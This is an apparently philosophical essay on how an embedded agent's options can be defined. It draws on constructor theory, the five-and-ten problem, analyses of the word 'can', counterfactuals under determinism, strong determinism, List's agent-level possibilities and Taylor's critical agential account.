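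It also gives a sensible answer to Soares and Fallenstein's question about the rock with "Low" written on it. Someone could repaint the rock, so it carries information, but it has no repertoire because it does not transform anything according to what is written on it. Their program that always outputs "Low" is a harder case. The computer running it could output "High" with a different program, so "High" is in the computer's repertoire, but the program itself can only output "Low". Whether "High" is an option therefore depends on whether the computer or the program counts as the agent.

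### The five-and-ten problem in task language

Let the substrate be a table and a wallet, and let x be the attribute of having both bills on the table and nothing in the wallet. Let y₅ be the attribute of having the $5 in the wallet and the $10 still on the table, and let y₁₀ be the reverse. Emmy's options are then the tasks x → y₅ and x → y₁₀. Both are possible, but that means only that some device or other could perform them. The more useful fact is about Emmy's own hardware, V:

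There is a program p such that V, running p, turns x into y₁₀.

The conditional that misled the original agent, "if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0", is true because A never outputs 10. The statement about V, by contrast, has no "if" clause about what Emmy does, so her taking the $5 cannot make it false. A sound formal system with an accurate description of V will never prove the opposite statement, that no program would get V to put the $10 in the wallet.

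One could build an agent that works from such facts. It would look for proofs of which tasks are in V's repertoire, choose the task whose output it likes best, and run a program that performs it. A task's specification includes its output, so the agent does not need a conditional to work out that x → y₁₀ ends with $10 in the wallet. The earlier argument from Löb's theorem depended on the agent taking the $5 if it proved the bad conditional. This agent does not act on that conditional, so the argument does not apply to it. If it finds the short proof that some program gets the $10, it takes the $10. It could even prove beforehand that it will not take the $5, and it would still value that option at $5 when comparing tasks.

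So taking the $10 remains possible even for an agent that provably will not take it. But a task describes only what happens to its substrates. If a bystander rewards people who leave the larger bill, x → y₁₀ includes the reward only if the substrate includes the bystander. Including the bystander is easy if he reacts to what is on the table, but much harder if he reacts to Emmy's source code, as the interviewer for the security job did. The outcome then depends on which program V contains, while Deutsch and Marletto require that the specification of a task never mention the constructor. This difficulty does not arise in the five-and-ten problem, where the outcome depends only on the agent's output.

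### A lock with 1,000 codes

The step from "some device could do it" to "V could do it" needs scrutiny, because a task counts as physically possible even when nobody has the knowledge or wealth to perform it. Deutsch calls such obstacles "parochial". One of his examples is turning hydrogen into gold, which a large enough particle accelerator could do. Ignoring parochial obstacles is reasonable for a law of nature, but they are most of the obstacles that an agent meets in a day.

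Suppose Emmy stands in front of a safe with a three-digit code, which she does not know. There are 1,000 codes, from 000 to 999. She has one attempt, and a wrong code jams the lock for good. She can use only the keypad. Let L_k be the lock whose code is k, and let c and o be the attributes of being closed and open. A device that types k opens L_k, so each lock taken singly is easy:

for every k, (c → o on L_k)✓.

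It does not follow that any device could open whichever lock it happened to face. That would be a different claim, about the whole set of locks:

(c → o on {L₀₀₀, L₀₀₁, …, L₉₉₉})✓.

Deutsch and Marletto separate these two kinds of claim in *Constructor theory of time*. A task on a set of substrates is possible only if a single constructor can accept any member of the set "without being informed" which one it has. Their example is reversing a quantum spin along an unknown line. Similarly, a device that can only press keys and always types 417 opens just one of the thousand locks. Choosing a code at random does not help, because it succeeds 0.1% of the time no matter how well the device is made.

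The claim about the whole set represents Emmy's ignorance quite neatly. It does not mention knowledge. It only lists the locks that she might be facing and asks for one device that can deal with them all. But it still leaves out her lack of equipment. A scanner might read the code from the mechanism inside the lock, and if no law forbids such a scanner, the task on the whole set is possible after all. Emmy, who has no scanner, is no closer to opening the safe. To describe her position, one has to restrict the devices to V and keep the "single device" requirement:

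- For every k, there is a program p such that V, running p, opens L_k.
- There is a program p such that, for every k, V, running p, opens L_k.

With only the keypad, the statement that begins "for every k" is true and the one that begins "there is a program" is false. Emmy's repertoire includes "open a lock with code 417" but not "open a lock with any of these codes". Constructor theory can express both facts, but it does not determine which of these tasks she is deliberating about, because that depends on what she knows.

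Deutsch's concept of wealth comes closer to an agent's actual position. He defines an entity's wealth as the set of transformations it could perform without creating new knowledge. Emmy's wealth does not include making gold or opening the safe. But wealth seems too short as a list of options. A chess player who has not yet found the winning move can choose to look for it, and may find it in the next minute.

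### What philosophers mean by ability

Philosophers studying the word "can" have met the same problem. In the 1970s Anthony Kenny argued that ability does not obey the usual logic of possibility. If it is possible that A or B happens, then A is possible or B is possible. But someone who draws a card face down from a shuffled pack is able to draw a card that is red or black, but is neither able to draw a red card nor able to draw a black one.

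Tasks on sets of substrates behave as Kenny thought abilities do. Suppose the set contains a pack of cards in every possible order, and devices can only draw from a pack unseen. A device that draws the top card performs {pack → red, pack → black}, which allows either colour, on every pack in the set. No device that draws unseen performs {pack → red} on every pack, and none performs {pack → black} on every pack.

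Kenny's other well-known point is that a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once without being able to hit it. *Ability and Possibility* traces many of the problems of the classical analysis to this kind of case. In that analysis, people are able to do something if doing it is compatible with the relevant facts about them and their surroundings, so even an accidental success proves ability. In constructor theory, as in Kenny's view, an occasional success is not enough. Marletto (2016) points out in *Constructor Theory of Probability* that people playing dice sometimes roll a seven, but this does not make "roll a seven under the rules of that game" a possible task.

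*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) also uses a darts player as an example. Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the board, says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Nothing about her body or the room rules this out, yet what she says is not clearly true. Excluding abnormal outcomes from her options would not solve the problem, because it would also be abnormal for a small child to utter the sentence "The world is everything that is the case", and Susie is plainly able to do that.

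Mandelkern and colleagues propose that people can do a thing if some action is practically available to them and, if they tried that action, they would do the thing. Whether an action is practically available depends partly on whether the agent knows that it is a way of doing the thing. Suppose the safe's code is 417. Emmy would open the safe if she tried typing 417, but she does not know that this is a way to open it, so on this reading she cannot open the safe. They also allow an objective reading, based on all the relevant facts, on which she can. The two readings correspond closely to the two statements about V and the locks.

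Emmy would still need counterfactuals under their account, since it explains "can" by what would happen if she tried. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, make the related complaint that the account takes for granted the ability to perform basic actions, such as raising an arm, which a person does without having to do anything else first. They find the same gap in an analysis that David Lewis left in his notes. For Lewis, someone can do something if some basic action would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that action. An obstacle is something that would still prevent the action if circumstances were slightly different.

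A repertoire may help here. An engineer could determine whether V has a program that moves its arm to the far side of the table without first listing what Emmy is able to do. But the answer depends on where V ends and the program begins, and locating that boundary is a serious problem.

### "I can take that bill now"

A task specifies intrinsic attributes and leaves out names, places and dates, so it cannot contain the "I", "that" and "now" in Emmy's thought about the $10.

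Constructor theory can replace the word "that" with an attribute of a larger substrate. For instance, if the substrate is an arm and a bill together, "within reach of an arm of this design" can be one of its attributes.

Deutsch deals with "now" by saying that whether a task is possible never depends on the date. If something could happen in the early universe but not today, the reason must be local physical conditions, such as pressure, which belong to the substrates. So if the wind is about to blow the $10 away, the wind has to be part of the task.

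Deutsch also defines a pharaonic version of a task, which includes building the constructor and finding the materials for it. (The name refers to the pharaoh who made the Israelite slaves find their own materials for bricks.) Whether this version is possible depends on local conditions, so a task may be possible while its pharaonic version is impossible at a particular place. An agent's options resemble pharaonic tasks more than ordinary ones. Deutsch expects the facts about pharaonic tasks to follow from the facts about ordinary tasks, but he does not derive them.

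The word "I" is harder to replace. Emmy might know that a device of a certain design, facing a table of a certain kind, has x → y₁₀ in its repertoire, but not realize that she is that device. No list of tasks, however long, would correct this mistake. People can make the same mistake when they read a medical file without noticing that it is theirs.

Constructor theory alone does not identify which device is Emmy. This is a real limit, but every other physical theory shares it, and it does not make the theory defective. Emmy has to find out from observation which device she is, and once she has, the facts about that device's repertoire are facts about her. The limit matters more if several devices fit the description equally well, as they do when an agent has copies.

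### Agents that learn and wear out

A constructor must keep its ability to perform its task. Emmy gets tired, changes her mind and will eventually stop working, so by Deutsch's argument about the machine with the failing battery, she would never have been a constructor for anything.

Tiredness is the smallest of these problems. *Constructor Theory of Life* notes that every real constructor wears out after a finite time if the laws of nature contain no design. Food can be included in the substrates, as the battery was. Deutsch shows how to describe a worn or clumsy device exactly. He replaces a task, such as turning a coin from heads to tails, with a family of more lenient tasks, each with a number ε that limits how much energy the process may waste and how far the coin may end up from the intended state. A real device can have the effect that one of these lenient tasks requires. Because the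 device still deteriorates, Deutsch treats it as the substrate of a further task, which is to make it perform the lenient task and leave it able to do so again.

Learning is harder to reconcile with the definition of a constructor. Deutsch allows a constructor's other attributes to change, but what the user must do to make it perform its task has to stay the same. An agent that has learned from its last choice may respond differently to the same table, so it may not meet this condition.

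Deutsch's concept of an abstract constructor offers a reply. To keep the ship of Theseus from changing shape as they replace its planks, the Athenians need a blueprint, perhaps on a scroll, and somebody has to preserve the scroll. Different Athenians do the work in each generation, so they need replacing too, along with the ideas that make them want to do it. The planks, the scroll and the people are therefore all substrates. None of them lasts. What does last is the information in the scroll and in the Athenians' ideas, and Deutsch concludes that this information comes closer than anything else to being the constructor. It is an example of what constructor theorists call knowledge. (For readers who doubt that an abstraction can cause anything, he suggests saying that it "codes for" the transformation.)

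On this view the constructor is Emmy's decision procedure, and her body is one of the things it maintains. The procedure could survive repairs, new parts or a move to another machine. This seems right for an agent that follows a fixed procedure, but it fits a learning agent less well. The Athenians' ideas lasted because they led people to reject rival ideas, whereas an agent that learns has to be willing to adopt rival ideas. One could reply that the rule by which Emmy learns persists. But if she can revise that rule too, perhaps nothing persists long enough to count as a constructor.

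Some options also destroy the agent that takes them. Emmy may be able to erase her own program and every copy of it. Afterwards, no device or abstract constructor could do it again. Yet she should be able to evaluate this option, even if only to reject it.

So we probably shouldn't require an agent to be a constructor. In Violaris and Marletto's quantum model, the machine states that can perform a task once include all the constructor states and usually others. An agent facing a single decision only needs to be in a state that can perform the task once. Without the requirement, though, an agent may be able to do each step of a plan from its starting state but not the whole plan, because the composition principle applies to possible tasks, not to what a particular device can do once. For example, Emmy may have enough charge to carry either of two boxes upstairs, but not both.

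### Who supplies the other program

Once V contains a definite program, it does only one thing with the table in front of it, because Deutsch and Marletto require determinism and the same device in the same state therefore can't produce a second result. Saying that x → y₁₀ is in Emmy's repertoire thus means that V would perform it with another program. Something has to put that program in V. Deutsch uses "user" for whatever presents a constructor with its substrates and so causes it to perform its task, and a user need not be a person. If something outside Emmy also supplies her program, then it controls her as Alexei controls the character in his game.

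Deutsch doubts that people count as programmable devices. He imagines that we receive a message from space, followed by some raw materials, and asks whether for every possible task there is a message that would reliably get us to perform it and leave us ready for the next one. A threat or an offer of the secret of immortality might work once, but the message would also have to stop our ideas from developing in any way that made us less obedient. He guesses that no message could do this, and that we are not universal constructors because we may not want to carry out arbitrary instructions. If he is right, the premise that an agent is a programmable constructor is least secure for people.

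The natural reply is to move the user inside the agent. Divide Emmy into a part that deliberates, D, and a body, V. D compares the tasks in V's repertoire and loads a program for the one it prefers. Both x → y₅ and x → y₁₀ are in that repertoire whichever program D loads. People seem to deliberate in much this way. Someone wondering whether to reach for a high shelf thinks about the length of an arm and the state of a shoulder, and does not first ask whether the decision to reach is itself one of the things a brain can produce. (Whether D could have loaded the other program, given everything that happened beforehand, is a question about determinism.)

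This reply needs a reason to draw the line between D and V where it does. A case that Kearl and Wallace take from the philosopher Keith Lehrer shows why. Mary has a pathological phobia of red candy, which reminds her of drops of blood, and someone offers her a bowl of it. She is unable to take a piece as things are, but she would succeed if she tried, because she would try only if she no longer had the phobia.

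If Mary's phobia belongs to D, then V is a healthy arm and taking the candy is in its repertoire, so the theory would wrongly count it among her options. If the phobia belongs to V, as a broken wrist would, the task is not in the repertoire and the theory would correctly exclude it. The definition of a repertoire does not determine whether the phobia belongs to D or V.

Mandelkern and colleagues would say that Mary has no practically available action, since she cannot reasonably conclude in favour of taking the candy. Kearl and Wallace answer with the case of Mari, whose therapist has misled her into thinking she has no phobia. Mari could reasonably conclude in favour of taking a piece, but she still can't take it. In *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, Kittle (2023) also argues that the account does not escape Lehrer's objection.

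An agent whose program makes it take the $5 looks uncomfortably like Mary, since something inside it prevents it from taking the $10. There may be a difference all the same. If D works properly, it would load the other program on receiving different information about what the bills are worth. Mary's phobia would not respond to a better offer. One could therefore count a task as an option for Emmy only if V can perform it and some description of the payoffs would lead D to choose it. In constructor-theoretic terms, D would be a device for turning descriptions of payoffs into programs:

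{"the $5 is worth more" → p₅, "the $10 is worth more" → p₁₀}.

This handles Mary, and Mari too. It also resembles the one decision-maker that a constructor theorist has actually specified in detail.

### Marletto's player

Marletto introduces a player to explain why people can use probabilities in a world whose fundamental laws contain none. Quantum theory without the Born rule is deterministic, yet no device can reliably predict the result of certain measurements. Deutsch in 1999, and later the philosopher David Wallace, asked how a rational person who knew this theory but not the Born rule would bet on such measurements. Marletto rebuilds their argument in terms of tasks.

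Her games use a substrate S, such as a die or a quantum particle, prepared with some attribute z. A device called an adder measures a number x on the substrate and adds it to the player's winnings:

{(x, p, 0) → (x, p, x + p)}.

Here p records the player's money before the game, and the last entry, which starts at 0, records it afterwards. If the number is definite in z, the game pays that number. If z is a quantum superposition of several numbers, nobody can predict the payoff.

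The player is a programmable constructor with three inputs: a specification of z, the rules of the game, and the physical theory that governs it. Its output is the value of the game, V(z), which is the sure payment that the player would accept as equally good. Its program has to meet two conditions:

- *Ordering.* The player can rank any two games, and its rankings are transitive.
- *Relevance.* Only two things may influence its output, namely whether the rules are followed and how much it predicts that its winnings will change.

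Under the relevance condition, the player's preferences cannot vary with time, because a clock is not on the list. The player must also give a game the same value whether it plays that game alone or with others, and no matter which of several physically different machines does the adding. Marletto shows that the value of two games played together is the sum of their values.

The central step concerns a game with two equally weighted outcomes. Suppose a particle is in a superposition of "pays $5" and "pays $10", and swapping the two outcomes leaves its state unchanged. Let V be the value of the game.

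1. Subtract $15 from every payoff. The $5 becomes −$10 and the $10 becomes −$5. The new game is worth V − 15.
2. Now reach the same game by another route. Swap the $5 and the $10, which changes nothing, and then reverse the sign of every payoff. The $5 has again become −$10, and the $10 has become −$5. Reversing all the signs reverses the value, so this game is worth −V.
3. Since the two games are the same, V − 15 = −V, and V = 7.5.

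Subtracting a fixed sum is easy to justify. The claim about reversed signs takes more physics, and Marletto derives it from the existence of entangled pairs with a particular symmetry, which quantum theory allows. For unequal weights she brings in a second system that splits the outcomes into equally weighted parts. The general result is

V(z) = Σ f(z)ₓ x,

where the numbers f(z)ₓ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In quantum theory they are the squared amplitudes, which the Born rule treats as probabilities. A game with weight 1/3 on $5 and 2/3 on $10 is therefore worth about $8.33. The player bets exactly as it would if these numbers were probabilities, although its program never assumes that they are.

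Marletto argues that most of the premises that critics of Deutsch and Wallace called subjective now follow from physics. This is true of the rule about signs. It is less convincing for the claim that preferences stay constant over time, because that claim follows from the relevance condition, which is a stipulation about the player's program. A player that preferred to have its winnings sooner would not break any law of nature, though Marletto would say that it was a player for a different game.

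The player assigns values to games it will never play, as Emmy must with the options she rejects. Offered a sure $5 and a sure $10, it values them at 5 and 10. No spurious proof interferes, because the player's inputs describe the game and contain nothing about what it will choose.

But somebody else decides which games are available to the player and specifies each one. The player's answer doesn't affect the die or the adder, and the formal model ends when the player produces a value, so something else must act on that value. The player is in Alexei's situation, except that the dice are quantum. Putting it in Emmy's situation would require including the player, and whatever acts on its answer, in the substrate of the game. The specification of z would then contain a description of the player's own program, from which the player could work out its answer before giving it.

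## Whether alternatives are open in a deterministic world

An agent that can work out its answer before giving it seems to have only one answer to give. Suppose Emmy takes the $5. Her arm would have moved the $10 if the part of her that deliberates had loaded a different program, but that part is a physical system too. If the laws of nature are deterministic, those laws and the state of the world long before anyone built her settled which program it would load.

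Chen (2022), in *Strong Determinism*, calls a theory deterministic if any two histories it permits that agree at one time agree at all times. Under such a theory, a lawful history in which Emmy takes the $10 differs from the actual one at every time. If she had taken the $10, then either some event would have broken a law or the entire past would have been different.

### A broken law or a different past

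In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) presents the dilemma as four plausible claims that cannot all be true. In this debate, a miracle is any violation of the actual laws. We assume that the laws are deterministic, no miracles occur, and Emmy takes the $5.

1. If she had not taken the $5, there would not have been a miracle.
2. If she had not taken the $5, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
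3. If she had not taken the $5, something that is actually true would have been false.
4. If Q and R would each have been true in that case, and together they guarantee S, then S would have been true as well.

The actual laws and initial conditions together guarantee everything that is actually true. So claims 1, 2 and 4 imply that everything would have been just as it is, which contradicts claim 3. Giving up claim 3 makes deliberation pointless, because every option would then have the same value. Most philosophers give up claim 1 or claim 2.

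David Lewis gave up claim 1 in 1979. On his view, if Emmy had taken the $10, history would have run as it did until shortly before her choice, and then a small miracle would have changed what she chose. For example, a transistor might have flipped against the laws of physics. This keeps nearly all of the past, including the bills on the table, but it means that every unchosen option would have required a violation of those laws.

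Cian Dorr gave up claim 2 in 2016. On his view, the laws would have held and the initial conditions would have been different. Philosophers call this backtracking, because a change now comes with a change earlier. The earlier change can be tiny. Chen describes a version by Barry Loewer in which people influence the past, but only its microscopic details.

In the case of the two bills, both views imply that Emmy would have been $10 richer, because neither a flipped transistor nor a few displaced particles in the early universe changes what a $10 bill is worth. The views run into problems when the payoff depends on the laws or on the past. Gallow adapts the following bets from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, for an agent who is certain that miracles never happen.

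| | No miracle ever happens | A miracle happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

Bet A is obviously better. But suppose the agent accepts Lewis's view and follows causal decision theory. If it takes A, it gets $10, but it believes that if it had taken B there would have been a miracle and B would have paid $11. If it takes B, it gets $1, but it believes that if it had taken A there would have been a miracle and A would have paid nothing. B looks better in both cases, so the theory recommends a bet that the agent is certain will pay $1.

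The same thing happens to an agent who accepts Dorr's view if the bets are about whether the initial conditions were the actual ones. Some philosophers reply that these are not genuine decisions, or that they are too strange for our intuitions about them to be trusted. That reply is less convincing for embedded agents, because a program that scanned Emmy's code yesterday and wrote down a forecast is also part of her past. She may therefore need to know whether the past would have been different if she had chosen differently.

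### Gallow's attempt to keep both

Gallow keeps the first three claims and rejects the fourth. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz summarizes and criticizes the proposal in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*.

The proposal represents causal influence by equations between variables. Let B be 1 if the agent bets that the laws are violated and 0 if it does not. Let M be 1 if there is a miracle, and let W be 1 if the agent wins. Then

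W := B × M.

In fact B and M are both 0. To find what would have happened if the agent had bet, we set B to 1 and keep M at 0, since betting does not influence M. W is then 0, so the agent would have lost. For a bet that the initial conditions differed from the actual ones, let C be 1 if they were the same. The equation is W := B × (1 − C), and C stays at 1, so the agent would have lost this bet too. Both results agree with common sense.

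But the agent cannot act differently under the same laws and from the same beginning. Gallow avoids this contradiction by requiring that every combination of values of a model's variables be possible. If there is no miracle (M = 0) and the initial conditions are the actual ones (C = 1), then B must be 0, so no model may contain all three variables. One model shows that the laws would have held and another shows that the initial conditions would have been the same, but no model can show both.

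Some of Schwarz's eleven objections target this restriction. He would expect two correct partial models of the world to combine into a larger correct one. He also imagines offering the agent one deal that pays if there are no miracles and another that pays if the initial conditions are the actual ones. Under the account, the agent should accept each deal. But the account cannot model a single deal that depends on both conditions, so it doesn't determine whether the agent should accept that one.

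Another objection is that the restriction may also be too weak. Suppose the laws contain an adjustable number that could be 0 or 1 and is in fact 1. Let L be 1 if laws of this form hold without violation, whatever the number's value. The agent could bet that a certain past event never happened, but declines because it knows the event did happen. Suppose also that if the number had been 0, the same initial conditions would have led to a history in which the event never happened and the agent did bet. Every combination of L, C and B is then possible, so the restriction allows the model, whose equation is W := C × L × B. Since C and L are both 1, setting B to 1 makes W equal to 1. The model therefore implies that if the agent had bet that the event never happened, it would have won.

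Gallow answered several of the objections in a comment below the post. One objection was that the proposal has to count other worlds as being as close to the actual world as the actual world is to itself. Gallow replied that otherwise one could define a variable that takes a certain value only in the actual world, and every other variable would count as a cause of it. This is a fair defence of the technique, but the past-event case still shows that the verdict can depend on how one describes the laws. An agent using this method would need a rule for choosing the description.

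### Possible tasks and the initial state

In constructor theory, moving the $10 into the wallet is a possible task whichever bill Emmy takes. This requires no miracle, because the laws permit devices that move bills, and no different past, because a task includes no history. However, the theory does not specify what would have been different if she had taken the $10.

The claim avoids the dilemma because it is about possible tasks, whereas the dilemma is about processes that the dynamical laws permit. *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) distinguishes the two. A permitted process is one that happens spontaneously in a system left to itself, given certain boundary conditions. Given the actual initial conditions, the laws permit only one process for the world as a whole, and in that process Emmy takes the $5.

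Physics usually treats the initial state of the universe as a fundamental fact, but Deutsch thinks that in constructor theory it should follow from the facts about which tasks are possible. Suppose it is a law that engineers could build a good approximation to a universal computer billions of years after the beginning. This law rules out every initial state that would make building one impossible. The resulting condition on the initial state might be hopelessly complicated to state, even if it follows from simple principles about information and computation. Deutsch expects further constraints from the principle that experimenters can test the laws of nature.

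Deutsch acknowledges that this may look like explaining the beginning by its purpose, but he does not consider that a serious objection. He suggests that treating the initial state as fundamental may itself be a remnant of the idea that God created the world at the beginning of time.

In 2012 Deutsch wrote that it "may well be" that the principles and the subsidiary theories together determine the initial state. In their 2026 paper, Deutsch and Marletto say more firmly that no law compatible with constructor theory specifies initial conditions, which "must be emergent consequences of the laws of physics". They compare this with the final state in ordinary physics. But that final state follows from the laws *and* an initial state, and they do not say what would combine with the laws to give the initial state itself. So it is unclear whether the facts about tasks only narrow down the initial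 state or fix it completely.

A toy case, which is not theirs, shows why this matters. Suppose there are three candidates for the initial state, S₁, S₂ and S₃. S₁ never leads to anything complicated. S₂ leads to a history in which Emmy comes into existence and takes the $5, and S₃ leads to one in which she takes the $10. The principle that universal computers are possible excludes S₁ and leaves two lawful histories. Emmy takes the $10 in one of them, but that history begins differently from the one in which she takes the $5, as Dorr would expect. If another principle also excludes S₃, the only lawful history left is the one in which she takes the $5.

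Moving the $10 into the wallet is a possible task in both cases, because the laws still allow other devices that could do it. So the task being possible does not show whether Emmy performs it in any lawful history.

Principles about computers and experiments seem unlikely to determine a single initial state. Two initial states that differ in the position of one particle seem equally suitable for computers, yet the difference might eventually lead Emmy to a different bill. But Deutsch also writes that what actually happens is an emergent consequence of what could happen. Taken strictly, this requires the facts about tasks to determine a single history.

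### Laws that permit only one history

Chen calls a theory strongly deterministic if its fundamental laws permit exactly one possible world, and so only one initial state. An ordinary deterministic theory permits many histories that never cross.

His most striking example is a toy universe based on the Mandelbrot set. Take a complex number c, start from zero, and repeatedly apply the rule

z → z² + c.

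For c = −1, the results alternate between −1 and 0 forever and stay bounded. For c = 1, they run 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and keep growing. The Mandelbrot set contains the numbers for which the results stay bounded. If each complex number stands for a point in a two-dimensional spacetime, the law could be that matter exists at exactly the points in the set. This short law fixes an infinitely detailed world without an initial state or any evolution in time. *Laws of Physics* adds that strong determinism can apply where the ordinary definition of determinism does not naturally apply. Strong determinism is therefore a useful comparison for constructor theory, whose laws do not mention time.

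Adding a law that lists the exact position and momentum of every particle at one moment would make any deterministic theory strongly deterministic. Chen replies that such a list is far too complicated to be a fundamental law. Deutsch's proposal would avoid this problem if it worked, because the complicated initial state would follow from simple principles. Chen's own realistic example, the Everettian Wentaculus, combines the deterministic evolution of many-worlds quantum mechanics with a simple law that specifies a unique initial state. If this theory is true, the history of the whole multiverse could not have been different.

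Strong determinism is a problem for action counterfactuals. If only lawful worlds count, there is no world in which Emmy takes the $10, so every conditional that starts from her taking it is vacuously true, including both that she would have been $10 richer and that she would have been $10 poorer. Conditionals like the false-seeming one in the five-and-ten problem therefore arise for every action that nobody takes.

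Backtracking, or letting the past differ, would still require different laws, because the actual laws permit only one past. Chen shows that if Emmy's choice made a difference to the past, as Loewer proposes, it would also make a difference to the laws.

Strong determinism would also challenge the definition of a possible task, though neither Chen nor Deutsch discusses this. Deutsch distinguishes tasks that nobody happens to perform from tasks that people could not perform whatever knowledge they applied. In a strongly deterministic world, the laws entail that nobody performs the tasks that go unperformed, so none of them merely happens to go unperformed. Deutsch could reply that the obstacle is still a lack of knowledge, and that people with the right knowledge would succeed. But the laws also entail that nobody acquires that knowledge, so the reply depends on another conditional whose antecedent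 is false in every world the laws permit. To keep the distinction, he has to treat possibility as primitive rather than define it by the histories the laws permit.

Chen lists three ways to live with strong determinism:

- Accept that the conditionals are all true, so that every event depends on every other, and obtain the direction of causation from the special condition of the early universe.
- Apply counterfactuals to parts of the universe instead of the whole, since a part can have many possible states even if the whole has only one history.
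- Allow counterfactuals about situations that break the laws.

Constructor theory best fits the option about parts, because its tasks are always about particular kinds of substrate. A table with two bills on it is a small part of the world, and the laws can allow many things to happen to tables of that kind. So it makes sense to ask what would happen to the bills if some device moved the larger one. But this does not show that Emmy, with the past she actually had, could have been that device.

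Chen holds that causal structure should not go beyond the laws, and so regards counterfactuals that break the laws as a departure from normal practice. Ismael argues in *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism* that causal structure does go beyond the laws. Dynamical laws relate the state of the whole universe at one time to its state at another. They specify how history would vary with the initial state, but not what would happen if one local quantity later varied independently of its usual causes.

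Ismael illustrates this with a car engine. If the engine were a closed universe, a rule for calculating its later states from its earlier ones would be enough to predict everything it does. But a mechanic needs to know what the engine would do if he acted on it from outside, and almost any set of global equations for two or more quantities is compatible with several conflicting answers to that question. In her view, then, the laws do not cover the situation in which Emmy takes the $10, so they do not rule it out.

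If Ismael is right, the dilemma rests on expecting too much from the laws. Constructor theorists would agree that a rule for calculating one history leaves something out, but they would put the missing information in the laws. Deutsch counts what equipment could or could not do to a crystal as part of physics, whereas Ismael thinks facts about the results of outside action are additional to the fundamental laws.

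### Several futures at the level of the agent

Emmy's past determines what she does only if we describe it in enough physical detail. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, Christian List argues that a description that detailed is wrong for questions about agents, and that an agent can have several possible futures even if physics is deterministic.

His argument uses a diagram of states at six successive times. A smaller version with three times is enough. Let each letter with a number stand for a complete physical state of Emmy and her surroundings:

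a₁ → b₁ → c₁

a₂ → b₂ → c₂

a₃ → b₃ → c₃

Each state leads to exactly one later state, so the physics is deterministic. The same states can also be described by what Emmy is doing. In a₁, a₂ and a₃ she is looking at the bills. In b₁ and b₂ she has stepped up to the table, and in b₃ she has turned away. In c₁ she is holding the $5, in c₂ the $10, and in c₃ nothing. Under this description her history branches, even though no physical history does. Looking at the bills can lead to stepping up or turning away, and stepping up can lead to holding either bill.

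One objection is that the branching only reflects our ignorance of her physical state. List replies that whether a system is deterministic at a given level depends on the states at that level. Her physical state would determine what she does next, but it is not part of the agent-level description. He and Marcus Pivato have also shown that a world could have an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, with no bottom level to settle whether the world is deterministic.

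List also thinks the agent-level description is real, because the sciences of human behaviour cannot do without it. Economists and psychologists explain a person's choice by the options they had and their reasons for picking one. Having several options does not make the choice random, since the person can have a good reason for it.

Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, accepts that such diagrams are coherent but denies that they capture what we ordinarily mean by "could have". He imagines a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom passes through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surrounding surface. At the level of the lights, either colour can follow a firing. Suppose a detector then measures a particular atom just after its release and shows that it is heading through the slit. Wright thinks it would be very odd to insist that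 the green light can still come on, and that the same applies to people. If it were already physically determined that all your atoms would be in London on Saturday, you could not have gone to Manchester.

He concedes that List has the right notion of possibility for explaining behaviour. He also objects that List has not shown this notion to be enough for moral responsibility. In correspondence with Wright, List replied that responsibility also belongs to the level of agents, not of particles. This part of the dispute matters less for Emmy, who wants to choose well and is not worried about blame.

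The detector matters because an agent with access to its own source code has something like a detector pointed at itself. The program is a much coarser description of the agent than the positions of its atoms, but it may still determine what the agent does with each input. If the agent-level state includes the program, the branches in the diagram may disappear. If the state leaves the program out, the agent can know more about itself than is contained in the description that is supposed to give it options. List does not discuss such agents. He could say that a psychological description should leave out code, as it leaves out neurons, but this is harder to defend for an agent that reasons about its code while deliberating.

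List's agent-level states resemble constructor theory's attributes in being sets of physical states, but his notion of possibility also differs from constructor theory's. He requires only that an outcome can follow from some state in the set, while constructor theory requires that it can follow reliably from every state. In the set {b₁, b₂}, Emmy has stepped up to the table. For List, both bills are possible outcomes, because each follows from some state in the set. But if Emmy and the table form an isolated system with only a timer running beside them, neither outcome follows from every state in the set. In constructor theory, going from {b₁, b₂} to "holding the $10" is therefore not a possible task, and nor is going to "holding the $5".

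### Starting from action

Decision theorists mostly start with physics, use it to define the consequences of actions, and describe an agent as something that chooses among those consequences. Jessica Taylor, who works on decision theory, reverses this order. Taylor's "critical agential account" starts with an agent that can observe, think and act. It defines consequences in terms of what the agent can do, and physical laws in terms of those consequences. The account is "critical" in that the agent's beliefs are guesses it tries to refute, as in Karl Popper's philosophy of science.

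Only an agent that can strike a match can test the claim that it will light if struck. If the claim is false, the agent can refute it by striking the match. For Taylor, this potential test gives the causal claim its meaning. A law of falling bodies works the same way. The agent chooses a height, drops an object, and compares a camera's record of the fall with the formula. The law then covers all the heights the agent could choose, including those it never tries.

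Emmy can refute "I will take the $5" by taking the $10, so for her it is not a law. Nor is "I will do whatever the function f says" a law for her, if she can compute f and then do something else. A reader objected that this refutes only a straw man, because determinism requires that some function fix the action, not that the agent know the function. The only machine able to compute it might be the universe, in real time. This is correct, and Taylor claimed to have refuted only a strong form of determinism in which the agent knows the function.

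The more serious test is an agent that believes it runs on a particular computer, C. In Taylor's terms this belief is false if the agent could adopt some policy that made its observations or actions differ from C's. It looks as if Emmy could always manage this by predicting what C will do and then doing the opposite. Taylor argues that she cannot:

1. C may run for ever, so Emmy cannot wait for it to finish. She has to pick a time t and simulate C up to that time.
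2. Since she runs on C herself, by the time she has simulated t steps, time t has passed.
3. What she has learned can affect only her later actions, so it comes too late for her to contradict the action at t.

If a faster computer outside her runs a copy of C and sends her the result before t, the message is a new input to C, and her action may depend on it. The outside computer has to give its copy the same message, but it has not yet computed what the message should be.

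The argument is sound for simulation, but simulation isn't the only way to predict a program. Anyone can tell what a program that always outputs "Low" will do without running it, and the agent in the five-and-ten problem finds a proof about its own action before it acts. The outside computer can sometimes succeed too, by trying each message on its copy and looking for one that comes true. No message will come true if Emmy defies every prediction, but if she simply likes money, "you will take the $10" will come true, and the computer can tell her so in advance.

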